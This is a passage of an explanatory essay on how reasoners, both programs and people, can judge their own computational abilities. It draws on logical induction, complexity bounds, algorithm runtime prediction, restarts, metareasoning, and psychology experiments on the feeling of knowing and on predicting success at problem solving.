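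"Logical Induction" defines good probabilities by treating them as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this criterion.

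The criterion forces the reasoner to learn about itself. Suppose that it regularly assigns 80% to certain sentences, but only 20% to the statement "my probability for this sentence is above 70%". A trader who sees the 80% can buy shares in the statement for 20 cents each, and each share will pay a dollar. To avoid losing money forever, the reasoner has to correct the 20-cent price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation by the same group, lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. The group designed logical inductors to satisfy only two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and efficient traders can't exploit them. The other ten, including self-knowledge and self-trust, follow from these two.

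The introspection theorem concerns a list of sentences that a program can generate efficiently. On day n, the logical inductor assigns a probability to the nth sentence, and it also considers the statement that this probability lies in a certain range, say between 60% and 80%. As n grows, the probability it gives that statement approaches 100% when the statement is true and 0% when it's false. It therefore learns both what its probabilities are (positive introspection) and what they are not (negative introspection). The guarantee excludes cases where the probability is very close to either end of the range. Mr Magoo also had trouble only with heights near the edge of what he could rule out, but his margin was fixed, while the logical inductor's shrinks towards zero.

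Contrary also causes less trouble for a logical inductor. Suppose a new version accepts on day n exactly when the inductor's probability that it will accept is below 50%. If the probability were clearly below 50%, Contrary would accept, so traders would buy; if it were clearly above, Contrary would not accept, so traders would sell. The theorem on paradoxical sentences implies that the probability approaches 50%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. This works because the framework requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so a stable price always exists. A predictor that must answer "yes" or "no" has no middle answer. A forecast of 50% is no help in planning, but it is reasonable for a program designed to do the opposite of what is predicted.

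The self-trust theorem is a probabilistic relative of the principle that Löb's theorem restricts. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, it considers the sentence at least 95% likely on that supposition. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold, so the reasoner can still distrust its future self about paradoxical sentences. According to another theorem, its current probability approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. A chess player who satisfied this condition would never think "I give the sacrifice 30%, but after two minutes of analysis I expect to give it 60%".

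The reasoner also comes to trust its theorem prover. Suppose the underlying theory is consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the reasoner assigns a probability to the claim that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from the theory. That probability approaches 100% as n grows. In keeping with Gödel's theorem, the reasoner never becomes certain that the theory has no contradiction at all.

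The theorems most relevant to finishing in time are about halting. They again concern lists of programs, with inputs, that another program can write out efficiently, though the listed programs may take any amount of time to run.

| Programs on the list | What the reasoner learns about the nth program by day n |
|---|---|
| All of them stop | The probability that it stops approaches 100% |
| None of them stops, and the theory can prove this for each one | The probability that it stops approaches 0% |
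| None of them stops, but the theory can't prove this | The probability that it stops within f(n) steps approaches 0%, for any computable f |

In the third case, the reasoner can never be certain that a program won't stop, but it learns not to wait for it. None of this contradicts Turing's result, because the theorems apply to lists of programs that all stop or all run forever. If a list mixes the two in a way that no efficient program could find a pattern in, the reasoner isn't guaranteed to tell them apart.

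All of these guarantees hold only in the limit. If someone replaced the reasoner's probabilities on the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from finitely many mistakes. A "day" is also one round of calculation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, which a reasoner facing a deadline has to do. The theorems therefore give no assurance to the chess player, who has only one game and two minutes.

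No program can calculate in general how many days are enough. Suppose one could compute, for any sentence and any level short of 100%, a day after which the logical inductor's probability for the sentence would stay above that level if the sentence was provable. We could then search for a proof while checking, for more and more levels, whether the probability was below the level after the computed day. If the sentence was provable, we would eventually find the proof. If it wasn't, its probability would settle below 100%, so we would eventually find such a case and know that the sentence was unprovable. We could therefore decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable, which no program can do.

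## When can an estimate of one's own computing ability be trusted?

No program can forecast quickly and correctly, for every method and every deadline, whether the method will finish in time. But a reasoner only needs forecasts about its own methods and the problems it meets. Duc suggests deriving them from complexity theory, which studies how the time a problem requires grows with its size. If a reasoner can answer a class of queries in at most f(l) steps, where l is the length of the query, it should have the answer within c·f(l) units of time, where c is larger for slower reasoners.

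The estimate is trustworthy under four conditions:

- The reasoner recognises which class the problem belongs to.
- Someone has proved that f is a worst-case bound for a method that solves the class.
- Someone has measured c for this reasoner using this method.
- The reasoner reliably picks this method when such a problem comes up.

The reasoner that tests numbers below 10,000 by trial division meets all four. If each division takes four seconds, it knows before starting that it will finish within 100 seconds. Testing 8,633 takes 96 seconds. But if someone gives it 10,403 and it doesn't notice that the number is too large for its method, it will still finish within 100 seconds, but it will divide by all 25 primes, find no factor, and wrongly conclude that the number is prime (10,403 = 101 × 103).

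### How long a truth table takes

Duc's main example is the exhaustive check of whether α follows from some premises in propositional logic. Logicians write the basic statements as letters, and k letters have 2^k combinations of true and false. A reasoner that checks a million combinations per second therefore has these limits:

| Letters | Combinations | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
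| 20 | About 1 million | About 1 second |
| 31 | About 2.1 billion | About 36 minutes |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10^18 | About 37,000 years |

The reasoner can make the estimate in almost no time because it only has to count the letters. If it has an hour, it can accept any problem with up to 31 letters. A reasoner ten times as fast could accept up to 35, so a large mistake in measuring speed changes the limit by only a few letters.

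Duc's own version of the bound is c·P(m)·2^l, where m is the total length of the premises, l is the length of α alone, and P is a polynomial that covers the time for checking one combination. This bound is too low, because the premises may contain letters that don't occur in α. Suppose the premises are p, "p implies q" and "q implies r", and α is r. The truth table has three letters and therefore eight combinations, but 2^l is only 2.

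No cleverer method could make the formula correct unless P = NP. Let α be the contradiction "s and not s", which follows from the premises exactly when no combination of truth values makes them all true. Since the length of this α never changes, Duc's formula would give a polynomial-time test for whether a set of premises can be true together, and such a test exists only if P = NP. Counting the letters in the premises as well as those in α, as the table above does, fixes the formula. A reasoner that used Duc's version would confidently accept problems it could not finish in time.

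### Safe but loose

A reasoner that relies on a correct worst-case bound never accepts a problem it can't finish, but it may refuse one it could finish easily. Suppose the premises are p₁, "p₁ implies p₂", "p₂ implies p₃", and so on up to "p₃₉ implies p₄₀", and the question is whether p₄₀ follows. The table's estimate for 40 letters is 13 days, but anyone who reads the premises in order can answer after 39 applications of modus ponens.

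The estimate improves if the reasoner recognises that this problem belongs to a narrower class. Every premise here either states a fact or has the form "if these things are true, then so is that one". Logicians call such premises Horn clauses, and have methods for handling them in time proportional to their total length. A reasoner that knows about this class can check that all the premises belong to it by reading them once, and can therefore replace an estimate of 13 days with one of a few seconds.

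A reasoner can safely start a problem if the upper bound on the time needed is below the deadline. It learns very little from a bound above the deadline, because the problem may still be easy for a reason that nobody has described.

### Knowing that a task takes too long

To rule out success in advance, a reasoner needs a lower bound on the computation a problem requires. Duc gives the example of someone eavesdropping on a message sent with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can easily read it. According to Duc, the sender relies on lower bounds from complexity theory to conclude that the eavesdropper would take too long to work out the message without the secret key.

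The sender has no such lower bound. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes, which Aaronson describes as conjectured. The fastest known method takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n for a number with n digits, and even this figure depends on unproved conjectures. The best proven time grows roughly like 2 to the power of the square root of n. Both figures are *upper* bounds on the time the eavesdropper needs, so they don't rule out a much faster method. The sender is confident because many able mathematicians have tried to find one and failed.

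Proving a useful lower bound on the time needed to factor large numbers would be a great achievement. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying, so a proof that no polynomial-time method finds the factors would also show that P differs from NP. The type of computer matters too, since Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time.

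Mathematicians have lower bounds for some classes of problems, such as chess on boards of any size. But a lower bound for a class implies only that *some* of its problems are hard, and chess includes easy ones, such as positions where White can checkmate in one move.

Some numbers, such as 8,633, are easy to factor. The next square above it is 93² = 8,649, and the difference is 16, or 4². So 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97. This method, which goes back to Pierre de Fermat, finds the factors in one attempt, while trial division takes 24. It works quickly whenever the two factors are close together. An eavesdropper could use it to break an encryption key made from two neighbouring primes, so encryption standards require the primes to be far apart.

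A reasoner estimating its own ability only has to consider the methods it has, whereas the sender has to consider every method an eavesdropper might use. If the reasoner has only trial division, it can be certain that confirming a prime near 8,633 will take all 25 divisions. If it can only fill in complete truth tables, it can be certain that 40 letters will take about 13 days. So "I can't do this in an hour by any method I have" is often much easier to establish than "nobody can". Establishing this is harder for a reasoner that might invent a new method along the way, because it can't list its future methods in advance.

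### Learning from past running times

Worst-case bounds on running time depend on a problem's size, but a program can take very different times on problems of the same size. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, note that theory does little to explain this variation, so they tried to predict it statistically from records of how long a program had taken on earlier problems.

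They tested 11 programs on 35 collections of problems. The tasks were to decide whether a propositional formula can be true (known as SAT), to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints where certain quantities must be whole numbers. They described each problem by up to 138 features. Some were as simple as the number of letters in a formula. For others, they ran a solver for two seconds and recorded how much progress it made.

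Random forests gave the best predictions overall. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts problems into groups by asking questions about their features. Hutter and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means that a prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. These are some of the results for random forests:

| Program and problems | Error on the logarithmic scale | Typical factor |
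|---|---|---|
| CPLEX on one set of environmental planning problems | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Minisat on software verification | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Minisat on a mixture from SAT competitions | 0.47 | 3 |
| Gurobi on a large, diverse mixture of integer problems | 1.17 | 15 |

A factor of three is a small error for the competition problems, because Minisat's running times on them varied by a factor of almost a million, but it matters more when there is a deadline. Suppose that a solver has 20 minutes for a problem predicted to take ten. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with the spread in the table, the solver has about a 26% chance of missing the deadline. Reducing that chance to 5% would require reserving about an hour.

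Hutter and colleagues stopped any run still going after an hour and, in their main experiments, recorded it as having taken exactly an hour. A model that learns from such records can't distinguish a problem that takes 61 minutes from one that takes a year. Hutter and colleagues' random forests made better predictions when the hour was treated as a lower limit on the true time.

Some methods failed badly on unusual problems. A form of linear regression, which was usually accurate to within about a factor of ten, had an average error of 2.7 × 10^8 on the logarithmic scale for CPLEX on the diverse mixture. At least one predicted time must therefore have been wrong by a factor with more than 200 million digits, though a prediction that extreme is easy to recognise as wrong.

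Choosing between methods requires less accurate predictions than meeting a deadline, since the reasoner only needs to know which method is likely to be fastest. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a program that predicts the running time of several SAT solvers and then runs the most promising one. According to Hutter and colleagues, SATzilla won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, even though its predictions tended to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. The program therefore did much of what Duc requires when he asks the reasoner to select a suitable procedure.

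Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, trained neural networks to predict how a program's running times would vary over repeated runs on the same problem. Across five programs, the networks predicted these distributions better than earlier methods did. *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness of Graph-based* (2025) modelled how long two programs spent searching for the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Its models accounted for more than 75% of the variation in running time on 658 test problems, but that figure alone doesn't show how often they would have correctly predicted whether a program would meet a deadline.

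*The Agent Capability Problem* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs no record of earlier running times. It divides the information the reasoner needs by the information each action provides, then multiplies by the time each action takes. Suppose one of 1,024 components in a machine is faulty, and a three-minute test can show which half of any group contains the fault. The reasoner needs ten tests, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one, so the estimate is 30 minutes. The calculation is less straightforward for mathematics. A reasoner trying to factor 8,633 in one sense lacks no information, because the number already determines its factors. How much the reasoner will learn from each division also depends on the factors it hasn't found yet.

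### When the problems change

Hutter and colleagues tested their models by cross-validation. They divided each collection of problems into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, using each part as the test once. The test problems were new to the models but came from the same collection as the training problems, so success is good evidence about similar problems and much weaker evidence about other kinds.

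*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) shows how much a change of problems between training and testing can affect accuracy, although it tests neural networks that solve SAT problems, not predictors of running time. On a set of large problems, a network trained on medium-sized problems was right 83.0% of the time, while one trained on small problems was right 58.5% of the time. Guessing would score 50% if the two answers were equally common.

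A reasoner can partly guard against this by comparing a new problem with those in its record. If it has only solved formulas with 50 to 100 letters, it should put little trust in its forecast for one with 500. But two problems can have similar features and still differ in a way that matters. A worst-case bound is safer in this respect because it holds for every problem in the class, including those unlike any the reasoner has met.

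### Runs that go on too long

Many programs make random choices as they search, such as which letter to try first. *Boosting search by rare events* points out that one run can "hang" on a problem that another run of the same program solves quickly. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, found that the time such searches take often fits a distribution with an infinite mean. Very long runs are rare in such a distribution, but they are so long that the average of past runs never settles down, however many the reasoner records. (A search through finitely many possibilities must end eventually, so the distribution can describe its running time only up to some very high limit.)

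Suppose that no run finishes in its first minute, and that after t minutes the chance that a run is still going is 1/t. Half of all runs finish within two minutes, but one in a hundred takes longer than 100 minutes and one in a thousand takes longer than 1,000. A reasoner that had timed ten runs would probably have seen nothing longer than an hour, and would greatly underestimate the risk of a very long run.

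The longer a run has lasted, the more additional time it is likely to need. After ten minutes, there is an even chance that it will need at least another ten, and after 100 minutes, an even chance that it will need at least another 100. With trial division, by contrast, each division brings the reasoner closer to finishing.

The reasoner can protect itself by giving up on a run that takes too long and starting again with new random choices. In the example, it might restart every two minutes:

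| Minutes | Chance of being unfinished without restarts | Chance with a restart every two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | Less than one in a trillion |

The restarts cut the average time from infinity to about three and a half minutes. They also make the reasoner's estimate far more dependable, since the reasoner can now be 99.9% sure of finishing within 20 minutes. In Duc's terms, they turn a method that often succeeds quickly into something much closer to a reliable ability, though each run still depends on chance.

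Gomes and colleagues found that restarts effectively eliminated the heavy tails in their experiments, and *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports that most leading SAT solvers now use them. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that some restart rule helps for every long-tailed distribution that satisfies mild conditions. But the reasoner still has to choose a sensible limit, because it would never finish if it restarted every 30 seconds in the example above.

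Restarts can also hurt when the running times don't have this shape. If every run needs about an hour, a reasoner that restarts every two minutes will never finish. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that restarts hurt every search method it tested on the Market Split Problem, which involves dividing customers between two sales divisions.

### Knowing one's own strategy

Two reasoners with the same information, the same rules and the same speed can still differ in the order in which they try things. Consider a reasoner that divides by the primes below 100 starting with 97 and working down, and compare it with the one that starts with 2 and works up:

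| Number | Divisions when starting with 2 | Divisions when starting with 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,633 = 89 × 97 | 24 | 1 |
| 8,634 = 2 × 3 × 1,439 | 1 | 24 |

Both reasoners have a worst-case bound of 25 divisions, and knowing that bound is enough for them to be sure of finishing within it. To make a tighter estimate, they have to know their own strategy. A reasoner that knows it starts by dividing by 2 can tell from the last digit of 8,634 that it will finish after one division.

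The order matters even more when memory is limited. Suppose a reasoner can hold only three sentences and starts with p, "p implies q" and "p implies r". It can derive q or r, but it has to erase a sentence to make room. If it derives q and erases "p implies r", it may never come to believe r. An observer who knows its premises and rules, but not its preferences, can't tell which belief it will end up with.

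Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, study this problem with a formal model of reasoners that have limited computing power and memory and reason about each other's beliefs. They show that such a reasoner can't be sure of ascribing the right beliefs to another, even in the limit (however long it reasons). But its ascriptions do become correct in the limit if it knows the other's reasoning strategy, including which sentences the other prefers to work on.

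Their result is about other reasoners, but part of it plausibly applies to oneself. A reasoner that doesn't know how it chooses its next step is in much the same position as an outside observer, and can't be sure of correctly predicting what it will come to believe. A designer can remove this obstacle by giving a program access to a description of its own strategy.

The result is much less useful for planning because it holds only "in the limit", with no date by which the predictions will be right. One way to use a known strategy is to simulate it. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) examine when a reasoner can correctly predict someone else's beliefs by working out what it would conclude in their place. A reasoner that simulates itself should get the right result, but no sooner than by doing the task. Knowing its strategy saves time only when it can see a shortcut, as it can with the last digit of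 8,634.

### What an estimate costs

An estimate can take longer than the task. In experiments by Hutter and colleagues, Minisat solved software verification problems in 0.89 seconds on average. Computing even the quick-to-compute features used to predict its runtime took an average of 4.9 seconds, and computing all the features took 59 seconds. The predictions were accurate, but anyone who only wanted the answer would have got it sooner by just running Minisat. On industrial problems, where Minisat ran for an average of 1,146 seconds, the quick-to-compute features took 24 seconds and were well worth computing.

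In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account of when thinking is worth the time. They treat a computation as an action whose value is how much it can be expected to improve the reasoner's eventual choice, minus what the reasoner loses by taking the time. A computation that couldn't change the choice has no benefit.

Suppose the chess player has ten minutes left and analysing the sacrifice would take two. A win is worth one point, and the safe move leads to a draw, worth half a point. She thinks the sacrifice has a 30% chance of winning and will otherwise lose, so without further analysis she should play the safe move.

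If she could complete the analysis, she would play the sacrifice in the 30% of cases where it wins and the safe move in the other 70%. That would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 points, a gain of 0.15. She is 95% confident of finishing the analysis in two minutes, which reduces the expected gain to about 0.14. If spending those two minutes loses her 0.05 points later in the game, she should analyse.

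Her estimate of her own ability doesn't need to be accurate here. The analysis is worthwhile as long as her chance of finishing it is above one third, because a third of 0.15 is 0.05. She would make the same decision if she put that chance at 60% instead of 95%, so she has no reason to refine it. An accurate estimate is useful only when the chance might be either above or below the threshold.

This reasoning seems to lead to a regress. Before analysing the sacrifice, she has to decide whether to analyse it, and before that, she could decide whether this decision deserves any thought. Each decision takes time, and *Computational Limits*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that time spent thinking about whether to reason may reduce the time left for the actual problem.

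The regress stops if the reasoner follows a fixed rule at some level without evaluating that rule. Russell and Wefald's programs used a quick formula for the value of the next computation, based partly on statistics from earlier problems. The formula assumed that the program would act immediately after that one computation. This assumption reduces the computation needed to decide whether to continue, but it can make a program stop too early, for instance when no single line of analysis would change its move but two lines together would.

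A simpler rule is to spend no more than 1% of the available time on estimating. With an hour, the reasoner would lose at most 36 seconds, even if the estimate were useless. It can also begin every problem by trying to solve it for a few seconds, which solves the easy ones and provides information about the others. Neither rule is perfect, but the reasoner can follow both without first working out whether they are worthwhile.

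### Stopping at any time

An anytime algorithm keeps the best solution it has found so far and can return it whenever someone interrupts, so its user doesn't need to forecast when it will finish. Duc's travelling salesman can use one without knowing whether he can find the best route by nine o'clock, when he has to leave. He starts with any route through all the towns, looks for changes that shorten it, and sets off at nine with the shortest route he has found.

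A reasoner with no deadline still has to decide when to stop. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which solutions improve with time, but the penalty for waiting grows steadily. The best time to act is after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the agent would have done better to act on its first guess. To stop at the right moment, the agent has to forecast how much more its solution would improve, which it typically doesn't know. A record of how quickly its solutions improved on similar problems would help, but is open to the same doubts as a record of running times.

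Anytime algorithms suit problems where a partial or imperfect solution has some value. They are less suitable for questions with a yes-or-no answer. A reasoner that is testing whether 8,633 is prime could report a probability if someone interrupted it. Of the 1,000 numbers from 8,000 to 8,999, 110 are prime, and the proportion of primes rises as the reasoner rules out small factors:

| Divisions done without finding a factor | Proportion of the remaining numbers that are prime |
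|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 12 | 76% |
| 23 | 98% |

These probabilities are sensible at each stage, and for most numbers that get this far they move towards the right answer. But with 8,633, the reasoner would be 98% confident after 23 divisions that the number is prime, and would then find the factor 89 on the next division.

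## How well do people judge what they know and what they can solve?

A reasoner testing whether 8,633 is prime by trial division can count the steps it has left. People rarely have such exact information when they judge whether they will remember a name or finish an essay by Friday. Psychologists have measured how good these judgements are, and they can be assessed by two standards.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates the problems someone will solve from those she won't. Suppose two students each solve five of ten exam questions. The first gave every question a 50% chance beforehand, so she is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The second gave 90% to the five she went on to solve and 80% to the other five. She discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because she expected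 to solve eight or nine. The second student knows which questions to attempt first, but the first has a better idea of her mark.

Many of the experiments measure discrimination with gamma, which is calculated from every pair of problems in which the person solved one and failed the other. A pair is ordered correctly if she ranked the solved problem higher. Gamma is the number of pairs ordered correctly minus the number ordered wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. If she ranked five problems and solved the ones she ranked first and fourth, she ordered four of the six pairs correctly and two wrongly, so her gamma is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. A gamma of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Overconfidence doesn't affect gamma because it depends only on the order.

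### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall the author of a novel may still feel sure that she would recognise the name. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) tested whether such feelings predict recognition. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, participants predicted whether they would recognise answers they had failed to recall, and their predictions were fairly accurate. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) added two other tests of what people still had in memory, including how well they relearned the answers. The feeling of knowing predicted performance better than chance, but far from perfectly.

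Duc's axiom of positive introspection doesn't cover these cases, because Hart's participants had already looked for the answer and not found it. A program that searches a list of sentences returns only "found" or "not found", but people who fail to find an answer also seem to sense when it is probably still in their memory.

One explanation is that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they can't recall it. This would give them something close to the easy check of memory that Duc's axiom suggests. Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, argues against this. He treats the accuracy of the feeling of knowing and its cause as separate questions, and proposes that the feeling comes from the attempt to remember. When someone searches for a name, fragments come to mind, such as a first letter or the sound of a syllable, and the more that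 comes to mind, the more strongly she feels that she knows the name.

On this account, people have "no direct knowledge of their own knowledge" (Koriat, 1995). The feeling of knowing is usually right only because the fragments that come to mind are usually right, so it should mislead people when those fragments are wrong. For example, someone who thinks of Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, has a lot come to mind and may feel certain that she knows the answer.

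Familiarity with a question can also strengthen people's feeling that they know the answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later try to recall the second word from the first. Producing some of the second words themselves, rather than reading them, helped participants recall those words but didn't strengthen the feeling of knowing. Participants had also rated the pleasantness of half of the first words in an earlier task, which strengthened the feeling without improving recall. In an experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, earlier exposure to either the question or the answer strengthened the feeling.

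*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) combines the two explanations. In this model, a person searches her memory only if the question first seems familiar enough, and what she finds may then strengthen her feeling that she knows the answer. This would explain how people can say "I don't know" so quickly. Someone who finds nothing familiar in a question about Mongolian tax law can stop without searching her memory, whereas a program has to check every item in an unsorted list before it can report that something is missing.

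### Recall it or work it out?

A person who sees 23 × 27 can try to remember the product or calculate it. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) made people choose between the two before they had time to do either. The problems were unfamiliar at first, but some were repeated until participants gradually learned the answers. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose, then either 1.4 seconds to start answering from memory or 20 seconds to calculate. A correct answer from memory paid much more than a calculated one.

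The participants usually chose well. They could mostly recall the answer when they said they could, and mostly couldn't when they chose to calculate. (The "feeling of knowing" here comes *before* any search, whereas Hart studied the feeling that remains after a search has failed.)

Reder and Ritter then varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. People's choices depended on how often they had seen the parts rather than the whole problem. Some problems used a familiar pair of numbers but switched the operation between multiplication and addition. People had never worked out the answers to these new problems, but they were just as likely to think they knew them as they were for the problems they had practised. Someone who had practised 89 × 97 until she knew the product would probably feel, for a moment, that she also knew 89 + 97.

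This result could also mean that people mistook the switched problem for the old one, began to recall the old stored answer, and based their choice on that. To rule this out, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, gave 25 people a long series of problems in multiplication and in an invented operation called "sharp". A quarter of the trials used special problems. On most of these trials, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen between recall and calculation, so people became familiar with the special problems but rarely knew their answers.

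People increasingly chose recall as the special problems became familiar. If they had been choosing by glimpsing an answer, they should have kept choosing to calculate. After Schunn and colleagues allowed for the total time people had spent looking at each problem, the special problems and the normal ones did not differ. Seeing a special problem without answering it did not speed up later answers, so it made people feel more strongly that they knew the answer without improving their knowledge of it.

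Discrimination was still high, with an average gamma of 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for sharp. A gamma of 0.82 corresponds to ordering 91% of the pairs correctly. Calibration is harder to judge from this experiment because the scoring favored trying recall even when it was unlikely to succeed. A correct recalled answer earned 50 points and a correct calculated one earned 5. People who calculated were right about 90% of the time, for an average of 4.5 points, so recall had the higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above 9%. When people chose recall, they were right about two thirds of the time, which looks overconfident but may only reflect the scoring.

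Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the 1992 task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. They measured discrimination with d′, a statistic that is 0 when choices carry no information. In 1992 it had been 2.04, and in 2009 it was 2.17. For someone with no leaning towards either choice, a d′ of 2 means being right about 84% of the time. (Paynter and colleagues call this calibration, but d′ measures discrimination.)

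The recordings differed within about 200 milliseconds of the problem appearing, depending on whether the person went on to recall the answer successfully or calculate it. The problems compared were about equally familiar, so the early signal may reflect more than how often someone has seen the problem. Paynter and colleagues found no such difference between trials where people calculated and trials where they chose recall but failed. But that comparison included fewer than five failed recalls per person, and only 19 of the 35 participants provided usable data for the main analysis.

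### Cheap, but not a reading of the answer

These experiments support the claim that people can quickly tell what they already know. In the experiment by Schunn and colleagues, people took about 0.6 seconds to choose whether to recall or calculate an answer, while recalling a correct answer took about 1.4 seconds and calculating one took more than seven. People make this fast judgement by predicting how a search of memory will go before they do it, and the experiments count against the idea that they find the answer first.

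Schunn and colleagues model memory as a network to explain why people would predict whether they know an answer instead of just searching for it. In their model, the numbers and the operation each link to a point that represents the whole problem, and this point links to the answer. Activity spreads along the links and reaches the problem's point before the answer. The feeling of knowing depends on how active that point becomes. It takes less work than recall because it uses an earlier stage of the same process. A problem with the same numbers as an old one but a different operation partly activates the old problem's point.

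This doesn't refute Duc's axiom, because a person who has the answer can still recall it and notice that she has. The fast feeling of knowing is separate from that recall, and it can be wrong in either direction. People felt they knew the answers to sums they had never done. Jean knew his dates but lacked the feeling, so he took them for guesses.

A false feeling of knowing is usually easy to correct. Someone who wrongly thinks she can recall the answer to 89 + 97 finds out within a second or two, when no answer comes to mind. The exception is when she recalls a wrong answer that feels right, as in the Sydney example.

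### Which problems will I solve?

In 1986, Janet Metcalfe compared how well people predict what they will remember with how well they predict what they will solve. She gave people trivia questions that they couldn't answer at once, such as the name of the underground people in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, and asked them to rank the questions by how likely they were to remember the answers later. They also ranked a set of puzzles by how likely they were to solve them. The trivia rankings predicted memory well, but the correlation between the puzzle rankings and success was not reliably different from zero.

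Metcalfe had used insight puzzles, which people tend to solve suddenly by seeing the problem in a new way. For example, if water lilies double in area every 24 hours and take 60 days to cover a lake, on what day do they cover half of it? The answer is day 59. People might still be able to predict their success on other kinds of problems, so *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) compared insight puzzles with school algebra, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9.

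Their second experiment tested advance estimates quite directly. They showed students one problem at a time and removed any that the student could answer at once. When five unsolved problems of one kind were left, the student ranked them by how likely she was to solve each within four minutes. She then gave each a probability, and only after that did she start work. The results cover 48 students:

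| | Algebra | Insight puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: gamma for the student's own ranking | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Discrimination: gamma for a ranking by how many students solved each problem | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Calibration: average chance of success that students predicted | 73% | 59% |
| Calibration: share of problems they solved | 55% | 34% |

Students' own rankings put about 70% of pairs of algebra problems in the right order, but only 54% of pairs of insight puzzles, which is not reliably better than chance. Calibration was poor for both. Students overestimated the share they would solve by 18 percentage points for algebra and 25 for the puzzles, though Metcalfe and Wiebe acknowledge that the evidence for worse calibration on the puzzles is weak. The true overconfidence may have been greater. Because gamma can't be calculated without at least one success, Metcalfe and Wiebe had to exclude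 21 students who solved none of the problems of one kind, which inflated the success rates.

The second row is the strongest evidence in the table against the idea that people have special insight into their own abilities. Ranking the problems by how many students had solved them predicted what a particular student would solve better than her own predictions did. Her results made up about 2% of the data behind that ranking, too little to explain the gap. Students' poor predictions on the insight puzzles also can't be explained by the puzzles all being equally hard, because a ranking by difficulty could not then have reached 0.77.

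The difference between algebra and insight problems is what the theory predicts. A student who sees x² + 6x + 9 can recognise the kind of problem and knows a method for it, so she can base her estimate on that. In the water lilies problem, finding the right way to look at it is nearly all of the work. By the time she knows which approach will succeed, she has the answer, just as a reasoner factoring 8,633 has the answer by the time it knows to try 89 first.

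Ackerman and colleagues have also studied an even earlier impression, the initial judgement of solvability, which is about whether a problem has a solution at all rather than whether the person will find it. In experiments published in 2019, Tirza Lauterman and Rakefet Ackerman showed people Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one piece missing, and swapped elements in some of them so that no rule fitted any longer. People judged within four seconds whether each grid was solvable and later tried to solve it with no time limit. The first impression predicted how long they kept trying and how confident they were at the end. But it was not always a good guide to whether a grid could be solved, because people were misled by the difficulty of the original puzzle, which had nothing to do with whether the altered version was solvable.

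### Getting warmer

An initial estimate might matter less if people could improve it as they worked. Metcalfe and Wiebe had students mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a line from "cold" to "hot". The marks rose gradually over the last minute before students solved an algebra problem, but with insight puzzles they hardly rose until students found the answer.

In another experiment from 1986, Metcalfe asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution every ten seconds, on a ten-point scale. On 78% of the problems they solved, the rating rose by at most one point before the solution. Ratings tended to climb more steadily when people were about to give a wrong answer, so on problems of this kind, a growing sense of progress suggested that the answer would be wrong.

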